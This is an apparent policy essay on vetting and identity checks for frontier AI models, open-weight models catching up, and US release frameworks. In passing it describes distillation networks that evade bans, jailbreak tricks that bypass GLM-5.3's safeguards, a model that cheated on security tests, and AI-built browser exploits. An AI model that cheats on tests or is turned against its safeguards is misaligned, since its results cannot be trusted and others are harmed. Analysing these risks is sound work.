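| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 during ten of those days |
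| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These are Anthropic's own counts and attributions, and it has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. It says it traced accounts through internet addresses and other request data, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff. The totals also vary between its statements. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reports that in June Anthropic had told US lawmakers that Alibaba used nearly 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges.

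Most of the labs reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. The operators use false identities, fake or stolen bank cards, and stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software send requests to a model. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to the second. The trade is fairly open in Beijing. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary office building there who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude.

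Spreading requests over many accounts can make each account look ordinary. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests through its 5,380 accounts. If it divided them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, about as many as someone who uses a chatbot for email might send.

Moonshot's customers thought they were using its own model, Kimi. One of them, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, and Moonshot forwarded the request to Claude. DeepSeek also forwarded requests to Claude from someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Export controls are meant to exclude users like these, but they apparently reached an American model without trying to, and no check on the account holder could have identified them.

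Organisations can also hide who they are. According to Anthropic, MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious links to MiniMax. A shell company may have a genuine registration number and address, and company registers may not show who really controls it.

The campaigns suggest that ordinary sign-up controls cannot enforce a ban on a whole country. They are weak evidence about how well document checks work, because Anthropic does not ask every user for a document. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts on either version of Mythos, which it offers only to vetted customers. That is some evidence for closely vetting a small group, although the labs may have found the public models good enough, or used Mythos without Anthropic noticing.

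Requiring an identity document and a live face check would make large networks of accounts more expensive, since each account would need a different real person. If each person charged $20, a network of 5,000 accounts would cost $100,000. A company the size of Alibaba could easily afford that, but finding and replacing thousands of people would take time. The check would be a much smaller obstacle to someone misusing a model on their own, who would need only one willing person.

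### What physical keys and monitoring add

The physical security key that OpenAI requires for Daybreak Blue works only with the genuine website, so a criminal who lures the user to a fake sign-in page gets nothing useful. But the key doesn't prove who is using the account, since a user can hand the key to a friend, or sign in and let the friend take over.

A key also protects only the sign-in itself. Once a user has signed in, the website gives their browser a token so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every page, and a thief who copies the token may be able to get in without the key. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters group stole more than 2,100 sets of these tokens, covering over 40 organisations, from one software company's systems in about 34 hours.

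API keys are even easier to reuse, because anyone who has a key can usually send requests with it. One member of the same group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. OpenAI's approved-address rule for GPT-6 Cyber does not apply to most customers.

Monitoring can find misuse that looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Many people might reasonably send a similar prompt, but tens of thousands of near-copies from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that somebody is collecting training data. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or a user in an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban accounts that fail to provide it. It can therefore concentrate its document checks on suspicious accounts and spare most users.

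In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the data that distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack. Identifying users accounted for only part of these results. Anthropic also made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning, which is more useful than its final answers for training another model.

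Anthropic says these defences cost it meaningful revenue, because the distillers it turned away were paying customers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that the company's filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September, so honest users can be charged for requests the filter blocks by mistake.

Distillation is also an unusually easy form of misuse to monitor, because it takes an enormous number of requests. But someone trying to cultivate a virus might ask only a few dozen questions over several weeks. That may leave no pattern for the company to find, so it would have to judge the questions by their content.

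### Why credentials are harder than identity

American doctors generally need a state licence and a registration with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) to prescribe strong opioids. A pharmacist can check both, and so does not have to judge whether the doctor seems trustworthy. Federal rules require doctors who sign prescriptions electronically to prove their identity beforehand and to authenticate their signature in two separate ways. The authorities can withdraw the licence or registration, and state databases record what pharmacies dispense.

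Security researchers don't need a licence to look for flaws in software they own, and no public authority keeps a register of them. Private certificates exist, but many good researchers never get one. Some publish under pseudonyms, so a company has to confirm that the pseudonym belongs to the applicant before it can count their past work as a credential.

A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. One attacker Anthropic investigated claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted. If so, the attacker had the kind of record that companies look for in a legitimate researcher.

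Independent researchers and students are difficult to vet because no organisation vouches for them. A bank can confirm that someone belongs to its security team, and it has a contract and a reputation to lose if it lies. A student may have only a university email address, which she could keep after leaving or lend to a friend. If exceptions are made for such people, others can exploit them. In February Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because those were the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

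Biology has more institutions that can vouch for people, and the Federal Select Agent Program has already approved several thousand people to work with dangerous pathogens. But an AI company that accepted only those people would turn away most vaccine researchers, who never handle the pathogens on the program's list. The company would have to ask universities to vouch for everyone else, and universities' standards would vary between countries.

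Even the drug register confirms only that a doctor has permission to prescribe. During the American opioid crisis, some registered doctors ran clinics that sold prescriptions to almost anyone who could pay. The DEA could find these doctors partly because pharmacies kept records of what they dispensed, and it could then revoke the doctors' registrations. An AI company can close a user's account, but without a shared register the user may be able to apply to a competitor the next day.

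Permission to test a particular computer system is sometimes easier to check than a person's profession. An AI company could ask a researcher to place a code on the website she wants to test, which only someone who controls the site should be able to do. This works for a bank testing its own website, but not for a researcher examining a web browser on her own laptop, because she is entitled to examine it but cannot prove that she will report the flaws she finds.

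### What users give up

Anthropic updated its privacy policy in July 2026 to cover document images, identity numbers, photographs or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates" (numerical descriptions of a face). Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* described strong opposition on Reddit, though its main evidence was an AI summary of one thread. Some users objected to Persona because one of its investors is Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded. When users of the chat service Discord made the same complaint earlier, Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, said Thiel had no role in the company's operations.

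A data breach is a more concrete danger than an unpopular investor. In October 2025 Discord said that attackers who broke into an outside customer service provider might have seen identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. People can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. Because Persona holds the images, a breach of Anthropic's own computers would expose less, but users have to trust a second company.

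Verification also links a person's legal name to everything they ask. Anthropic promises not to train models on the identity data or share it for marketing, but it will hand data over when valid legal process requires it. During the June shutdown, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy about citizenship, which adds to what a government could demand. An Iranian exile who asks for help with encryption may reasonably worry more about such a record than an American who asks the same question.

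Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users will respond by switching to companies that do not ask for identification, or by running models on their own computers. Their departure would hurt security as well as Anthropic if they included the people Anthropic most wanted to watch.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

Companies could apply some of these rules while learning less about their users. Suppose a university confirms that a virologist works there, then puts a digitally signed record of her name, date of birth and post on her phone. If an AI company asks whether she has a current post at an approved laboratory, her phone can send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that she has a signed record of such a post without revealing anything else in the record.

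The company still needs to recognise her if she misuses the model, or she could return under a new account after every ban. Her phone can combine a secret number with the company's name to produce a pseudonym. She would always have the same pseudonym at that company but a different one at every other company, so companies could not combine their records about her. This would also limit her to one account per company, making large networks of accounts harder to build.

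Such a credential shares some weaknesses with a passport check. The virologist could lend her phone to someone, and the university could approve people carelessly. The credential may deter misuse less than a passport check does, because the company has no name to give the police. Some designs let an independent body reveal the name under a court order, which restores part of the deterrent but requires users to trust that body.

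The European Union has told its member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These should let people prove selected facts about themselves, such as their age or citizenship, though Anthropic does not yet accept digital IDs. A wallet could prove someone's profession only if an institution had issued a credential for it, so a self-taught security researcher would still have no professional credential to present.

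## Do controls still help when open-weight models catch up?

Identity checks work only on people who have to ask a company for access, and nobody has to ask for an open-weight model. On 13 June 2026, the day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, according to the legal and security site Lawfare. Within six months, both models named in the order, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had downloadable rivals. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, scores about as well as Fable 5 on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, does about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

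Critics of vetting argue that it burdens honest users and only delays attackers. A hospital's security team has to fill in forms and may still be refused, while a criminal can wait a few months and download a comparable model without an identity check. No company can take that model back once it is released. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was already too late to keep these hacking skills among well-meaning users. On this view, s, the share of harm in the earlier calculation that would happen anyway, approaches 1 as soon as a comparable model can be downloaded, and vetting then prevents almost nothing.

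How strong this objection is depends on the length of the delay and on what people do with it.

### How long is the lag?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that puts models from different years on one scale. It measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

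The research organisation Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write exploits. In October the highest-scoring open-weight model on the index was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, with 160 points, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Barry used this comparison in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to estimate a lag of six to seven months. The best closed models had reached 171 by then, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), which warns that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

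Other estimates of the gap fall between two and ten months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) averaged the gap in general ability over the first five months of the year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 on general ability and hacking.

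| Estimate | Open-weight model | General ability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | – |
| Edwards and Emberson | Several | 4 months | – |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | – | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on networks |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | – | 6–7 months |

Open-weight models may be further behind in hacking than in general, but part of the difference between the first and last rows comes from when the estimates were made. Epoch AI made its estimate more than a month after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, but before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Epoch AI also counted Claude Mythos Preview as a closed model, whereas Raschka left out models that the public could not use. For GLM-5.2, CAISI found the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in hacking.

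AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. In December, AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held". Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months later, in November.

### Why a benchmark lag can mislead

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out in July. AISI and CAISI then tested it on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. The most dangerous result is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the victim's computer. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none, according to CAISI (2026). Anyone judging by the general index would have greatly overestimated the danger from this model.

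Benchmarks can also make open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months where the questions were public but 8–10 months where they were private. Public questions may have been in a model's training data, or its developer may have tuned the model to do well on them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model got some of its correct answers in security tests by cheating.

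Other errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. AISI did not try to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. More importantly, all these comparisons measure capability and leave out whether a model will agree to help an attacker. The public versions of the strongest closed models refuse most requests for exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same tricks failed on Claude. The testers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI also had little trouble getting past the safeguards of the open-weight models it tested. For an attacker who cannot pass vetting, the best model available may therefore already be an open-weight one, even if it is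 far less capable than the strongest closed models.

### Can defenders use the delay?

Differential access and Toner's adaptation buffer both depend on defenders using the delay well. Project Glasswing's partners had a little under five months between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and they found thousands of serious flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported a spike in published vulnerabilities after Mythos. Both findings suggest that defenders used the time well, but finding a flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and the fix has reached them.

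*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes code changes before it ships them to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out what the published fixes repaired and build an attack. It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer.

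So the many fixes that a head start produces can also guide attackers. In the same experiment, though, attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla repaired on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already send out weekly updates, but that may still be too slow against an attack that takes half a day.

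A simple model shows what a head start could be worth. Suppose that attackers do damage in proportion to the defensive work still left to do, and that defenders get through that work at a steady rate. If defenders finish a share x of the work before attackers get the model, the share of the damage they avoid is

1 − (1 − x)²

The formula includes a square because a head start both reduces the initial damage and shortens the time attackers have to cause it. The table assumes a six-month lag, and the other numbers are illustrative.

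| Case | Work finished in six months | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Software, where the work takes a year | 50% | 75% |
| The same, but vetting shuts out so many defenders that they work at half speed | 25% | 44% |
| A field where the work takes ten years | 5% | 10% |

The second row bears on an argument Zhipu made when it launched GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, not just the companies that a closed lab selects. Excluding these groups does a lot of harm in the model, but a head start for the other defenders is still worth having. The model also overstates the benefit of restrictions because it treats the number of flaws as fixed. Programmers introduce new flaws every day, and each new AI model finds some that the last one missed.

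Vetting for access to software therefore makes most sense for abilities that no downloadable model has yet, and it should end for each ability once a downloadable model has it.

### Is a downloaded model hard to run?

The largest open-weight models do not fit on an ordinary computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte per weight, it would fill the memory of nearly 90 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Needing that much memory would be a serious obstacle if attackers had to own the hardware.

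People who lack the hardware to run open-weight models can rent it, or pay one of the many companies that host the models. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with the older Claude models it resembled. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, it cost $1.19. Hosts don't seem to look closely at what their customers are doing. Ament and colleagues described their attacks on Firefox as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like criminals, and no provider, including Zhipu, refused or stopped them. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware also catch up. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that they match the frontier within a year.

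The skill required is a better obstacle than the hardware. The Firefox team spent more than $100,000, much of it on experiments and on building a realistic environment to practise in. A beginner would not know how to do that. But someone only has to do it once, and criminals already share and sell such tools.

### Is the delay worth as much in biology?

Nobody has measured open-weight models' lag in dangerous biology as carefully as their lag in hacking, and AISI warns against inferring one from the other, but there are signs that the biology lag is also short. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their models often knew more biology than human experts. Even with a lag of ten months, downloadable models would have reached that level by mid-2026.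 The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which came out that June, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks. The model refused none of the dual-use tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Protecting people against biological threats generally takes longer than updating software. Vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and cleaner indoor air can take years to provide, so only a small part of the work can be done in six months (last row of the table). Some defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, could be put in place much faster if governments required them.

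Averting ten percent of a very large harm can still be worthwhile. Suppose a new ability would bring a 1% chance, over ten years, of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 100,000 deaths, and a six-month delay would avert nearly 10,000 of them. That would justify a lot of paperwork for the few biologists who need the ability. But about 90% of the risk would remain, so a government that took the danger seriously could not rely on delay in biology as it might in software. It would have to prevent the weights from being released at all, or build defences against such a pandemic.

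### Does distillation explain the catching up?

Restrictions might also lengthen the lag by making it harder to copy closed models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The reasoning behind the answers is the most valuable part to copy, because it contains worked solutions that the stronger model's developer found through long and expensive trial and error. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

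On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). An American official told Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026) that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

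NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies made a similar argument in a letter against banning open weights, which OpenAI later signed. According to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, they rejected the accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi on stolen material and wanted narrower laws against real misappropriation. Many of the signatories make money when people run open-weight models, and Anthropic also has a financial interest because it sells competing models.

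Kimi K3's failure on the hardest exploits fits the American account quite well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. If a closed model refuses to write exploits, a model distilled from it has few to learn from and ends up strong in general but weak at hacking. In that case, safeguards and vetting protected the skill they were meant to protect.

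Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared three months later and matched Mythos 5 on AISI's three networks, although Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos. Zhipu's description of *GLM-5.3* suggests another way to catch up. The company says that it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and got every improvement from further training, during which hacking skill "developed faster than we expected". A model that gets better at long programming tasks apparently gets better at breaking programs too. The gap was also small before anyone in Washington was talking about industrial-scale distillation. Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model from 2024, was 71 days behind on Raschka's index.

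Distillation probably does explain some of the catching up, but I would not expect the gap to open wide without it.

Anthropic's new defences seem to have cut off most of the data that distillers were collecting, which will allow a better test. If the American official is right, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027.

### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". Requiring a licence for the weights would not work, because US export law does not cover published material and nobody could enforce the licence against downloads.

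Controls could still apply before and after a model is published. Developers need chips to build one, and the United States already restricts the sale of chips to Chinese firms and, since November, their rental. Once a very large model is published, most people who want to run it need somebody else's data centre. The host can see who is paying and stop serving them, which the model's developer can't do. Rules for hosts wouldn't cover an attacker with his own hardware, but they would cover the cheap and convenient services that the Firefox experiment used.

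### The options for open-weight models

Governments could accept that open-weight models will catch up and plan around the lag. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, and its regular tests of open-weight models show roughly when that time runs out. This option is the cheapest and the easiest to carry out, but it suits software much better than biology.

Governments could restrict releases of open-weight models. *Responsibility follows control* would allow this only when safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That high bar is sensible because a restriction would take a useful tool from everybody. But the United States can directly stop only American releases, and on Raschka's measure the best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so a ban would leave attackers with the stronger model.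 Some officials have suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US government's AI risk review should apply to open weight models*, which opposes a ban but wants developers of open models to have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. Honest security teams would obey a ban on using Chinese models, but criminals would ignore it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would rather have the United States build safer open-weight models of its own, though attackers could still choose the less safe ones.

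Controls on computing power affect Chinese developers without needing their consent. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Despite China's small share, its companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead. GLM-5.3 is also a warning against relying on these controls, because Zhipu made a much more dangerous model without training a new base model.

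The remaining option is an agreement with China, the only government that can prevent most of these open-weight releases. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source but also for "security and controllability", and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. Chinese companies do show some concern about the danger. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Beijing also has a reason to restrict releases, because anyone who downloads a hacking model could use it against Chinese hospitals and power stations.

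An agreement would need many developers to comply. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven in China with highly capable open-weight models, and other countries can build on models that have already been released. Two days after the June order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Breaches would be easy to notice because publishing a model is a public act, but by then people would have copies of it.

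## Who decides, and who is shut out?

No American law sets out who may use a frontier model. AI companies choose most of their own customers, but by late 2026 federal officials were also influencing when models came out and who got them first. They did this through an executive order, private requests, an unpublished framework and the threat of export controls.

### An order that disclaims licensing

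President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

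In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for those models. A developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets the model. The developer and the government then choose the "trusted partners" who get it next.

The order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but that clause applies only to the framework. Agencies keep their existing powers, including those under the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot sue under it.

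Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could help an expert design a biological virus might fall outside the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps. Developers might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal computer systems that hold sensitive details about the strongest models could also attract attackers.

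### The request to OpenAI

In June, before the framework was in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

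About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI gave officials the companies' names and the officials gave feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI complied but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others.

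The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, then examined the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the government had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official denied the source's claim, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, July 2026).

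As the official said, no law obliged OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026). It had also changed its launch plans at the government's request two weeks after the government forced a rival's models offline.

### A framework nobody can read

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the document, so even the companies rely partly on memory, according to Axios' September *Scoop* (2026).

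Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at the briefings who spoke to Axios for its August *Scoop* (2026). They said it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't define either condition. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several agencies take part. It is unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

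The framework leaves out open-weight models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding them. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that some experts told Axios the exclusion could give Chinese developers an edge.

When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, it was 64 days behind the best public closed models. If the closed model it had just matched had first spent 30 days with the government and then 13 days with selected partners, as GPT-5.6 did, the public would have got that model 43 days later, and Kimi would have been only roughly 21 days behind. The real delay could be shorter, because a company can run its own final tests during the review. The selected partners would still have had the closed model early.

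In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. It was still secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A less sinister reason for the secrecy, a Semafor columnist suggested, is that the government has not yet worked out how to test these models and so has little to hide.

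### The September accord

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

Under deadlines the companies set, each has to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

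These deadlines cover how companies supervise their models, not who may use them. The accord therefore leaves the companies and the secret framework to determine who gets access.

| Step | What the public can see | What is secret or missing |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Full text | The hacking test and its threshold |
| GPT-5.6 preview | OpenAI's statements and press reports | The criteria for approving customers |
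| August framework | Press reports | The text and the list of trusted partners |
| September accord | The commitments and deadlines | Any means of enforcement |

### Is this licensing without a law?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the president now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. Congress has not explicitly given the president this authority. Conner says the order against Anthropic was also a warning to every other developer, so the framework is "voluntary" in name only.

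Conner's think tank opposes Trump, but people on the right make the same charge. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute predicted that the system would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

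Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, sits on a White House task force, where he is responsible for the government's dealings with AI companies. When an interviewer asked him in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of technology. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours.

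The best argument for Michael's position is that if officials had to wait for a new law before acting on a dangerous model, they might be too late. A model can go from failing a hacking test to passing it within months, while Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that events had already "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI.

But Michael's view is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that companies alone decide when to release their models. It also means that foreign customers, such as a hospital in Lyon, suffer because of a dispute between an American company and its government.

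Several companies want Congress to set the rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the government "doesn't have the tools it needs" and should use a light touch that is still enough to do the job. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Under a law, companies would know in advance what they have to do, and their competitors would be bound by the same rules.

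Michael distrusts companies that ask for regulation. He says they want the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that their rivals don't do it first. That reason is selfish, but it can also be a good one, because a company that delays a model on its own loses customers to a rival that doesn't, and only a common rule removes that disadvantage. The better reason for suspicion is that large companies can afford the lawyers and testing staff that a licensing law might require, while a new competitor may not be able to.

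A law could also be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI did not finish the tests by a deadline. The requirement would therefore have little effect unless CAISI had enough staff to test every new model in time.

### Who is left out

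Allied governments and foreign companies have the least control over their access. The June order cut off French and British users as completely as Russian ones, without notice. A European power company that had built Mythos into its security work had to do that work without it until Washington and Anthropic settled their dispute. RUSI notes that Microsoft had already tried to reassure Europeans by promising to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend service.

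Nobody is negotiating access for independent researchers. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organisations had approved access by August, but the government had not published how it chose them. De Mooy argues that researchers, small firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to bargain for access. A programmer in Nairobi who maintains software that thousands of companies use may need a strong model as much as those companies do, but is unlikely to have contacts in the Commerce Department.

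Some researchers are left out even though their job is to check the models. Outside evaluators need more access as models improve, and RUSI found no shared understanding of how much is enough. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it.

Small American companies can lose out both as customers and as developers. As customers, they may have no one to prepare an application or prove that their security is good enough. The June order does direct officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". This could help some of the least protected organizations, but only if someone also helps them use the tools.

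Small developers have to guess at rules that their largest competitors have seen. Nolan reports that some open-source developers also fear customers will prefer models they see as "government-approved". If so, open-source developers would lose business because their open-weight models are exempt from the review.

### The response abroad

Governments that cannot rely on American models have reason to build or adopt others. RUSI reported in June that the European Commission had announced measures on technological sovereignty, including a proposed law to expand the computing infrastructure that frontier AI needs. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned what they called the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

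Elsewhere the focus is more on cheaper models for local languages and needs. Latin America has Latam-GPT, and Southeast Asia, India, Africa and the Gulf have similar projects. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei has been marketing DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

Most of this began before the June order. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT in February, and Europe was worried about depending on American technology long before Fable came out. But the order proved that Washington would cut off its allies, which makes it easier to win support for spending money on alternatives.

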